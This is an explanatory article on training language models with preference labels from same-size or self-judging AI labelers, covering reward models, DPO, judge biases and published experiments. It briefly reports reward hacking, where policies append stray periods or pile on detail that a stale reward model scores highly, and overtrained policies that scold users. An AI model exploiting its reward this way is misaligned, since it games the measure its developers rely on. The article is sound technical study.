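# Same-size AI labelers and self-rewarding loops in preference training

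## What does it mean for a model to be trained on labels from its equal?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of its answers to the same prompts, have the better answer in each pair identified, and adjust the model so that answers like the better ones become more probable. The model being trained is the *policy*, and whoever or whatever judges the answers is the *labeler*. People are the labelers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while a language model does some or all of the labeling in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lower cost is a large part of RLAIF's appeal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones.

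When the labeler is a large, capable model and the policy is a small one, it is fairly clear that the small model picks up some of the large one's judgment. The situation is odder when the labeler has no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) than the policy, or is the policy itself.

### From example answers to preference pairs

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of every token in a set of curated example answers, weighting them all equally (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The examples show what a good answer looks like but don't compare it with a worse one. The resulting model is the *supervised baseline*, and most claims about preference training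 are about how much a policy improves on it.

Preference training supplies the comparison. For a prompt $x$ the supervised baseline produces two answers, and the labeler picks one. The chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a *preference pair*. In the older version of the method, developers first use a large set of such pairs to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the supervised baseline with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

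$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to answer $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that set, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the probability of that choice is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is about 1.31.

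Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the supervised baseline. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange text that happens to score well, or give only a handful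 of high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known solution for any reward: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the reward-model loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

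$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $h_\theta(x,y)$, $\beta$ times the log of a probability ratio, is the *implicit reward* of an answer and replaces the reward model's score. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the change is largest for pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. DPO needs no new answers while it runs, so a developer can collect a batch of pairs, train on it, and then start again with a new batch from the improved policy, as self-rewarding loops do.

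These formulas are the same whoever did the labeling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the model will learn the AI's biases as readily as its good judgment. In mathematics and programming, developers can now often avoid this problem because, as Wang and colleagues describe, the reward can be whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Much of what people want from a model, such as a good summary or sensible advice, has no such test.

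### A language model as judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice of prompting a model for verdicts its usual name, and they separated comparing two answers from grading one answer alone. (Either can include a reference solution where one exists.)

Lee and colleagues used a typical comparison prompt for summaries. It opens with instructions, gives the source text and two candidate summaries, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The researchers then took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4, which gives some indication of how close the choice was. In a variant, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing.

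The order in which an AI judge sees two answers is known to affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. Those models are long obsolete and the test was deliberately hard, but researchers still run each comparison in both orders. They then either average the two results, as Lee and colleagues do, or count a disagreement as a tie.

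To grade a single answer, Lee and colleagues prompt for a rating from 1 to 10, take the probability-weighted average of the ten possible ratings, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$, and rescale it to between −1 and 1. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-point scheme. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification before the score, and the researchers average three sampled scores because the scores vary.

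Scoring answers individually is convenient because the number of pairwise comparisons needed to rank them grows with the square of the number of answers. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. The second warning is quite relevant to a loop that replaces its judge every round.

A developer can train a reward model on the judge's verdicts, which is called *distilled feedback*, or use the judge's scores as the reward without a reward model, which is called *direct feedback*. In a self-rewarding loop, the developer uses the scores to pick the best and worst of several answers as a preference pair for DPO.

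### Measuring the policy and the judge

The *win rate* of one model over another is the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers its answer, so 50% means the two are level. If a study allows ties, however, the two models' win rates add up to less than 100%, and a model can clearly beat the other with a win rate below 50%. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators. Much of the work on self-rewarding instead uses a strong outside model, often through AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent.

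Judges tend to like long answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 list-style answers with reworded copies of their own items, and both Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time (GPT-4 did so 9% of the time). Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore proposed estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the predicted probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to opponent $b$ on instruction $x$ is

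$$\sigma\left((a_m-a_b)+c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)+(d_m-d_b)\,g_x\right)$$

where the $a$ terms stand for the overall quality of each model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical spread of that difference, $c$ is the strength of the length effect, and the last term allows for how hard the instruction is. The function $\tanh$ flattens out, so extra length counts for less and less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*.

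Controlling for length can change win rates substantially. One GPT-4 version's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail. After length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation between the model rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjusted win rate is still an estimate of what one AI judge would prefer, and it corrects only for length, so a judge's preference for bulleted lists, for example, would still affect it.

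*Judge accuracy* is the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people picked. It measures the labeler, whereas win rate measures the policy. Guessing yields 50%, and the practical ceiling is well under 100% because people disagree with each other. On the summary comparisons that Lee and colleagues used, human annotators agreed only 73–77% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of the cases they studied, about as often as people agreed with each other.

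### Four arrangements that look alike

The term "AI feedback" covers several setups that differ in what the labeler could add. Most of the examples below come from Lee and colleagues, who used PaLM 2, a family of Google models ranging from extra small (XS) to large (L). Yuan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2.

| Labeler | Example | Can the labels improve during training? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | Lee and colleagues: PaLM 2 L labels summaries for a PaLM 2 XS policy | No. The labeler is fixed, though it starts with an advantage over the policy |
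| A different model of the same size | Lee and colleagues: a general instruction-following PaLM 2 XS labels for a PaLM 2 XS policy with extra training on summaries | No. The labeler is fixed |
| A frozen copy of the starting policy | Lee and colleagues: in helpful dialogue, a single PaLM 2 XS checkpoint is both judge and starting policy | No. The judge scores new answers as they come, but always by the same standard |
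| The current policy, updated each round | Yuan and colleagues: a Llama 2 70B model scores its own answers, and each new version takes over the judging | Yes. They can also get worse |

A labeler with the same number of parameters as the policy but a different training history may well know something the policy does not. For this reason, Lee and colleagues do not call their summary experiment strict self-improvement, although the policy trained with a same-size labeler did beat its supervised baseline. They reserve the term for their dialogue experiment, where the labeler and the starting policy are the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). Yuan and colleagues argue that keeping the reward model fixed limits what the policy can learn, whereas a policy that judges its own answers might become a better judge as it becomes a better writer.

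### Constitutional AI

RLAIF goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which described how Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. Anthropic began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. The model answered prompts that people had written to provoke bad behavior, criticized each answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

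AI labels enter in the second stage. The starting policy generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A *feedback model* then received the conversation, one of 16 human-written principles drawn at random, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). Its probabilities for the two options became a soft label. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities became so extreme that the researchers had to clamp them to between 40 and 60 percent. This method is distilled feedback because the researchers used the labels to train a reward model, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning against it.

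In the main version, the feedback model was a pretrained model with no preference training. The version with step-by-step reasoning used the helpful RLHF model instead. Bai and colleagues don't directly state the feedback model's size, but they refer to "52B RL-CAI labels", and the policies in their main experiments also had 52 billion parameters. So the labeler in the first RLAIF experiment was probably a related model of the same size as the policy. The feedback model produced the labels before reinforcement learning began, so they did not improve during training. Bai and colleagues mention updating the labels during training as a future possibility.

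People were still involved. The reward model learned from 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all made by human labelers, and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by AI. The step-by-step labeler had also learned from human helpfulness labels. People wrote the principles and the worked examples in the judge's prompt.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies as more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems, because the final test used a different standard from the human labels. Crowdworkers in the test had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, but evasive answers tended to win when the older human labels were collected. With too much training, the AI-label policies also developed faults, such as scolding users or adding stock reassurances to their answers.

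### What could an equal teach?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe the difficulty using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing cannot add information that the input lacked. If the same model produces both the answers and the verdicts on them, training on those verdicts cannot add anything the model did not already contain. This problem applies when the labeler is a frozen copy of the policy, but not when it is a larger model or a human.

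The judge's prompt adds some outside information. Sixteen principles or a five-point scheme describe what people want from an answer, and a policy could learn to follow such guidance without having it in the prompt. But the guidance is the same few sentences for every question, so it cannot establish which of two accounts of a medical condition is true. To decide that, the judge has only the information the policy already has.

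Worse, the model and its labeler are likely to share mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, treats RLAIF with the model as its own judge as one way to train a model to agree with itself, but a model that agrees with itself can still be wrong. If the policy has learned something false, its copy will tend to prefer the answer containing that falsehood, and training will then make that answer more probable. Judges may also favor their own style. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists favoring similar models among the known biases of AI judges. In early work, Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with human verdicts, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, but they thought their data too limited to settle the matter. In a same-size or self-judging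 setup, though, every answer comes from the judge itself or a closely related model, so a general preference for that family's style would do little to separate one answer from another. The damage would come from finer preferences, where the judge rewards whichever of two answers is more typical of what it would have written.

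## Did a same-size labeler beat the supervised baseline?

In a summarization experiment by Lee and colleagues, first published in September 2023, human raters preferred the policy trained with a same-size labeler to its supervised baseline 68% of the time, even though the labels were surprisingly poor. About half of that lead seems to have come from writing longer summaries.

### The experiment

The task was to summarize Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues made the supervised baseline by fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS for one pass through about 123,000 posts with human-written summaries. The labeler was another PaLM 2 XS model that had been instruction-tuned (trained on many kinds of tasks phrased as instructions) but not trained with reinforcement learning.

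The XS labeler compared pairs of summaries from a dataset that OpenAI released in 2020, not the policy's own summaries. The dataset has 92,000 pairs, and the two summaries in a pair often came from different models. People had already judged these pairs, but the reward model learned only from the XS labeler's labels. The labeler's prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage in a summary, and included an instruction to reason before choosing.

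The researchers started the reward model as a copy of the supervised baseline, trained it on the labels, and then trained the policy against it with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes a sampled answer more likely if its reward is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. For each new post, three raters ranked the different policies' summaries, with no ties. Before the rating, the researchers removed stray periods and spaces that trained policies often added at the end of a summary, possibly because the reward model gave them high scores.

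### How large was the gain?

The win rate over the supervised baseline was 71% with the much larger PaLM 2 L as labeler and 73% with human labels. The 3-point gap between the two AI labelers has a p-value of 0.07, so a gap at least that big would turn up about 7% of the time if the labelers were equally useful. That falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it isn't evidence that the labelers were equally good.

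Length complicates the comparison. The policy trained with the large labeler wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, against 132 for the supervised baseline. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from the ratio $r$ of the two summaries' lengths:

$$P(\text{rater prefers the trained policy})=\sigma(a+b\,r)$$

Setting $r=1$ gives the estimated win rate for summaries of equal length. The rate falls from 68% to 59% for the same-size labeler and from 71% to 59% for the large labeler, so the difference between them disappears. The same-size labeler's lead over an even split shrinks from 18 points to 9.

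The length correction could err in either direction. Longer summaries can be better because they cover more, so the regression may remove some real improvement along with the raters' preference for length. The corrected estimate is also noisy. In the main comparison, the policy trained on human labels beat the baseline 73% of the time before correction and 61% after it. In a separate comparison, the figures were 74% and 67%, so the corrected rate differed by six points while the raw rate differed by only one. A corrected win rate of 59% therefore suggests a modest gain, but its size is uncertain. The gain may also depend on the task. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after length correction.

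### How good were the labels?

The XS labeler agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for PaLM 2 S, the next size up. Bai and colleagues had also found that more capable models were significantly better at identifying harmful answers.

| Source of labels | Labeler's agreement with people | Reward model's agreement with people | Win rate over baseline | After length correction |
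|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Much of the XS labeler's trouble came from position bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and in 99% of those cases it chose the second position. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs.

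Averaging the labeler's probabilities over both orders can recover a preference even when its verdict depends on the order. Suppose the labeler gives summary A a probability of 0.30 when A comes first and 0.90 when A comes second. It favors the second summary both times, so the two verdicts conflict, but the average for A is 0.60, a weak preference for A. If coming second adds 0.30 to either summary's probability, averaging cancels that bias exactly. The reward model then trains on a soft label of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, and its loss on this pair is lowest when it scores A about 0.41 points above B. With a label of 0.95 for A, that gap would be about 2.9 points. Pairs on which position outweighed content therefore tend to influence the scores less than pairs on which the labeler confidently chose the same summary in both orders.

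If averaging left labels on the 56% of pairs that were position-driven no better than chance, labels on the other 44% would have to be right about 79% of the time to produce 62.7% overall. The labeler may therefore have been quite good on a minority of pairs and nearly useless on the rest, though the published figures can't confirm this.

Another option is to discard the inconsistent pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), which used a calibrated judge to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model, kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which both orders gave the same winner. The same rule would have removed more than half of the XS labeler's pairs in Lee and colleagues' study.

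Small judges can also be biased toward their own model family. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Qwen2.5 judges with 7 billion parameters or fewer favored their family's answers significantly more than larger judges did. This bias probably mattered little in the Reddit experiment, because the OpenAI dataset is older than PaLM 2, so none of its summaries came from the labeler.

The reward model's 66.4% accuracy is higher than the labeler's, but the two figures come from different samples. Lee and colleagues measured the labeler on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs from the training data, and kept only those on which the human annotator had been highly confident. They measured the reward model on a held-out set and describe no such filter for it. If the held-out set included close calls, it was the harder test, and the reward model's advantage would be larger than it looks. A reward model can in principle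 be more accurate than the noisy labels it learns from, but these two figures don't demonstrate it.

It is also unclear how much label accuracy matters for the final policy. In a side experiment with PaLM 2 L, a better prompt raised the labeler's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time in a direct comparison (55% after length correction). Yet the much larger drop from 78.0% to 62.7% lowered the win rate against the supervised baseline by only 3 points. The reward model trained on the worse prompt's labels even agreed with people more often than the one trained on the better prompt's labels, 77.9% against 74.2%. The researchers concluded that the only reliable way to assess a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people rate the results.

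### Why this was not strict self-improvement

This experiment doesn't count as strict self-improvement because the labeler had been instruction-tuned. Some of the gain could be transferred from what the labeler learned in that tuning, much as abilities transfer from a larger model.

The experiment also used information from outside the XS models in other ways. The pairs came from OpenAI's dataset, so the reward model was trained on a wider range of summaries than the policy would have produced alone. The researchers had also tested eleven labeling prompts with PaLM 2 L and chosen the one that produced judgments closest to human preferences.

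The choice of the final checkpoint matters most. Lee and colleagues first picked four checkpoints that earned high rewards on validation prompts. They then had an off-the-shelf language model judge each one against the supervised baseline, read about a dozen examples themselves, and chose the checkpoint that did best on both counts. The human raters saw different posts, so this doesn't invalidate the 68%. But policies often get worse if they train too long against an imperfect reward model, and someone relying on the XS labeler alone might have chosen a worse checkpoint.

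### Later tests with text models

The closest follow-up also came from Google. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, again trained PaLM 2 XS to summarize Reddit posts, and two of the researchers had worked on the earlier paper. Their method is online DPO. At each step the current policy writes two summaries, the labeler picks one, and a DPO update follows immediately. They repeated the experiment with labelers of three sizes and had Gemini Pro, another Google model, compare the results with four other policies:

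| Labeler | Win rate over supervised baseline | Over DPO on a fixed set of human labels | Over RLAIF with PaLM 2 L as labeler | Over RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS (same size) | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

The same-size labeler again produced a policy that beat the supervised baseline and about matched RLHF. Human raters scored the quality of the policies similarly, with averages of 3.41 out of 5 for the same-size policy, 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for DPO on human labels. The 82.3% is not directly comparable with the earlier 68%, because it comes from an AI judge and is not corrected for length. Guo and colleagues note that their method tends to produce significantly longer answers.

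Labeler size mattered much more here than it had for Lee and colleagues. With the large labeler, the policy won about 82% of comparisons with DPO on human labels, but with the same-size labeler it lost most of them. The near-tie between large and small labelers in the first experiment may therefore be specific to that setup. Even a labeler *smaller* than the policy still helped somewhat. When PaLM 2 XS labeled answers for a PaLM 2 S policy in helpful dialogue, the policy beat its baseline 77.4% of the time, compared with 92.2% with PaLM 2 L as the labeler.

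An earlier experiment with an open model is less encouraging. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B, without any prior fine-tuning, as both labeler and policy. It compared this same-size RLAIF with its own method, also called RLCD, which needs no labeler because it prompts the model for one good answer and one bad answer. Human raters compared RLCD with the untrained model and with the RLAIF policy, giving paired scores that add up to 9. On harmlessness, RLCD scored 5.44 to 3.56 against the untrained model and 5.62 to 3.38 against the RLAIF policy. For story outlines, the scores were 6.02 to 2.98 and 5.97 to 3.03, respectively. If same-size RLAIF had helped much, RLCD's lead over it should have been clearly smaller than its lead over the untrained model. That was true only for helpfulness, where RLCD scored 6.52 to 2.48 against the untrained model and 5.88 to 3.12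 against the RLAIF policy.

This evidence is indirect and comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the weak result. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good or bad, so a weak labeler's choice between them is mostly noise. In one of their examples, both answers help the user damage someone's reputation, but LLaMA-7B gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. When the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA generated the training data for both methods, RLAIF nearly matched RLCD on harmlessness and helpfulness. In the Reddit experiment, the PaLM 2 XS labeler had two advantages over LLaMA-7B, because it could follow instructions and many of its pairs came from two different models.

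Training for the labeling task may matter more than the labeler's size. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used Meta's OPT models and found that policies trained on labels from a small, task-specific model performed about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 125-million-parameter labeler did better than GPT-4 in some cases. GPT-4 was only prompted, whereas the small model was specialized for the task.

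*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, but did not test a same-size labeler. Llama criticized and rewrote its own answers, and the much stronger GPT-4o chose between them in the preference stage. Compared with the supervised baseline, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, while the average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model also kept repeating polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers used for supervised fine-tuning, so the problem came from the small model's own text rather than the preference labels.

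By 2026, a same-size judge could serve as the baseline to beat. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with Haiku 4.5 itself supplying the rewards. Training on Haiku's unaided scores is the "weak model grading baseline", and training on scores from the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sets the upper bound. The tested method falls between them and uses a limited amount of written feedback from Opus to improve Haiku's grading.

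### A model that checks its own image descriptions

The largest gains from same-size labels appear in models that take both images and text. These models often *hallucinate*, here meaning they describe things that are not in the picture. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, with itself as the labeler.

The researchers had the labeler check individual claims instead of choosing the better of two descriptions. A separate text model split each description into claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. The labeler answered the questions by looking at the image, and a description lost one point for each claim the labeler rejected. The researchers then paired higher- and lower-scoring descriptions of the same image to train the policy with DPO. They ran four rounds, each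 with new descriptions from the latest policy.

| Measure | OmniLMM before | After training on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object (Object HalBench) | 19.4% | 4.5% |
| Answers with any hallucination, by human rating (MHumanEval) | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| General ability with images (MMStar) | 39.7 | 40.9 |

The human ratings cover only 146 examples, but they point the same way as the automatic test, and general ability did not suffer.

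Breaking the descriptions into claims seems to have been essential. Yu and colleagues tested this on a smaller policy, LLaVA 1.5 7B, which hallucinated objects in 54.5% of its descriptions before training. When the labeler gave each description a single overall score, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and the trained policy still hallucinated in 53.1% of descriptions. When the labeler scored each claim separately, agreement rose to 96.7% and the hallucination rate fell to 20.6%. Agreement is a lenient measure here, since a pair counts as correct if people find the two descriptions equally good. These labels came from a larger model, but OmniLMM also reached 90.0% agreement when it labeled for LLaVA using claims. This suggests that a model can judge the parts of an answer well even if it judges whole answers poorly, at least when it can check each part against an image.

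OmniLMM had some help from a Llama 3 8B model, which split the descriptions. That model was trained on examples generated by the much larger Llama 3 70B. Neither Llama model judged whether a claim was true, but OmniLMM's labeling task would have been harder without them.

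## Is it better to use the judge's scores directly or to train a reward model on them?

With a same-size judge, Lee and colleagues got better summaries by using the judge's scores directly than by training a reward model on its labels. The reason is less clear, because the two methods differ in several ways at once. Later experiments suggest that the method of converting a judge's assessment into a number matters at least as much as whether a reward model is used.

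### What each method involves

In distilled feedback, the judge makes all its comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. For the Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 XS made up to 184,000 comparisons, two for each of the dataset's 92,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on the soft labels for two or three passes, until its accuracy leveled off, and then froze it. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the summaries that the policy wrote.

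With direct feedback, the judge rates each new summary as the policy writes it, so there is no labeling stage. Eight passes through about 117,000 training posts require more than 900,000 ratings, assuming one summary per post in each pass.

| | Distilled feedback | Direct feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge does | Compares two existing answers | Rates one new answer |
| When the judge runs | Once, before reinforcement learning | Throughout reinforcement learning |
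| What scores the policy's answers | A frozen reward model | The frozen judge |
| Main extra cost | Labeling the pairs and training the reward model | A judge call for every answer |

When the judge is the same size as the reward model, direct feedback requires little extra computation. Lee and colleagues' reward model was also a PaLM 2 XS, so a model of that size had to read every new summary under either method. Direct feedback saved them the labeling and the reward-model training. With a large judge, direct feedback can require more computation than distilled feedback, which uses the large model once per pair and a small one after that. Lee and colleagues chose the XS judge for their direct experiments to save computing power.

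A judge that compares answers during training needs more calls than one that rates them singly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to judge $n$ answers to one prompt. Rating each answer takes $n$ calls, comparing every pair in both orders takes $n(n-1)$, and comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the others takes $2(n-1)$. For eight answers, that is 8, 56 or 14 calls.

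It is also easier to change what a direct judge rewards, because you only have to edit its prompt, while a reward model would have to be retrained on relabeled pairs. In helpful dialogue, Guo and colleagues edited the judge's prompt to prefer "helpful and short" answers, and the policy's average answer fell from about 120 tokens to about 90. Asking for "very short" answers brought it down to about 40. Human ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 for the short answers and 3.26 for the very short ones, which was still slightly above the supervised baseline's 3.19.

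### The direct score

Lee and colleagues call their version of direct feedback direct RLAIF. The reward is the judge's probability-weighted rating of a summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), rescaled to between −1 and 1. They don't give a formula for the rescaling, but if it is linear, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{s(y\mid x)-5.5}{4.5},\qquad s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

Suppose the judge reads a summary and gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8. The weighted mean is $1.2+3.5+2.4=7.1$, and the reward is about 0.36. For another summary, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the mean is 6.9 and the reward is about 0.31. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so a judge that wrote down a single score would probably rate the summaries equally, while the weighted mean keeps a small difference between them.

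The policy learns from differences between scores rather than their absolute level. The reinforcement learning algorithm subtracts the reward it expects for each post, so a judge that scores everything one point too high does little harm.

### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, while the policy's answers keep changing. Suppose the more detailed summary is usually better in the training pairs. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for detail, which works well on summaries like those it has seen. The policy then learns to write summaries with more detail than any in the training set. The reward model's training data doesn't show where detail stops being useful, so the model may keep rewarding more of it.

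Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch. An initial mismatch exists when the training answers came from another model, and a gradual one develops as the policy changes. The Reddit experiment had both, since the reward model learned from summaries OpenAI had collected years earlier.

More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the answers in the training set, but a different one is generally best for the policy's later answers. So even with unlimited preference data and reinforcement learning, the policy may not reach the best result.

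Some experimental evidence also points to staleness. *MetaRM* (2024) reports that as reinforcement learning goes on, a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt move closer together, leaving the policy with less to learn from. (This could be partly because the answers themselves become more alike.) *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested a remedy that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers. The policy learned faster and earned a higher true reward than with a fixed reward model. Lee and colleagues mention periodically training a new reward model as another solution, but a slow one.

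Direct feedback avoids part of the problem, because the judge hasn't been fitted to a fixed set of old answers. But the judge is still frozen, and it can still judge some answers badly. Aggarwal and colleagues note that ready-made judges often become unreliable when the policy's answers become unusual. *EvoRS* (2026), which trained models for writing and roleplay, found that even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable if it stayed fixed during training. Removing the reward model therefore delays the point at which the reward goes stale, but probably doesn't prevent it.

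### The same-size comparison

For summarization, Lee and colleagues compared direct feedback from PaLM 2 XS with their same-size distilled policy. Human raters gave these results:

| Comparison | Win rate | After length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback over the supervised baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled feedback over the supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct feedback over distilled feedback | 60% | 56% |

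The difference between 74% and 68% is statistically significant, and so is the 60% head-to-head win rate, but those tests use figures that aren't corrected for length. After correction, direct feedback's head-to-head win rate falls from 60% to 56%, so some of its advantage seems to come from length.

The policy trained directly on the small judge's scores also did at least as well against the baseline as the policy trained on distilled labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. The PaLM 2 L policy won 71% of its comparisons with the baseline (59% after correction). If distillation lost nothing, the policy trained with the larger judge should have done clearly better.

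In helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, direct feedback beat the supervised baseline 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues' distilled dialogue policy beat it 63% of the time, but its labels came from PaLM 2 L. They did not train a dialogue policy on distilled labels from the same checkpoint, so this result is weaker evidence for choosing between the two methods.

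### Which difference mattered?

Lee and colleagues suggest that direct feedback did better because it queried the judge itself and avoided staleness. They describe the two summarization policies as differing only in the reward function, which is true, but the reward functions differ in at least three ways. The distilled reward model can become stale. It was also trained on labels from comparisons, whereas the direct judge rated single summaries. Finally, it averages over many labels, which should have favored distillation.

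The switch from comparing summaries to rating them individually could explain a lot. Position bias may have left many of PaLM 2 XS's comparisons close to chance, even after averaging over both orders. Rating avoids this bias because the judge sees only one summary at a time.

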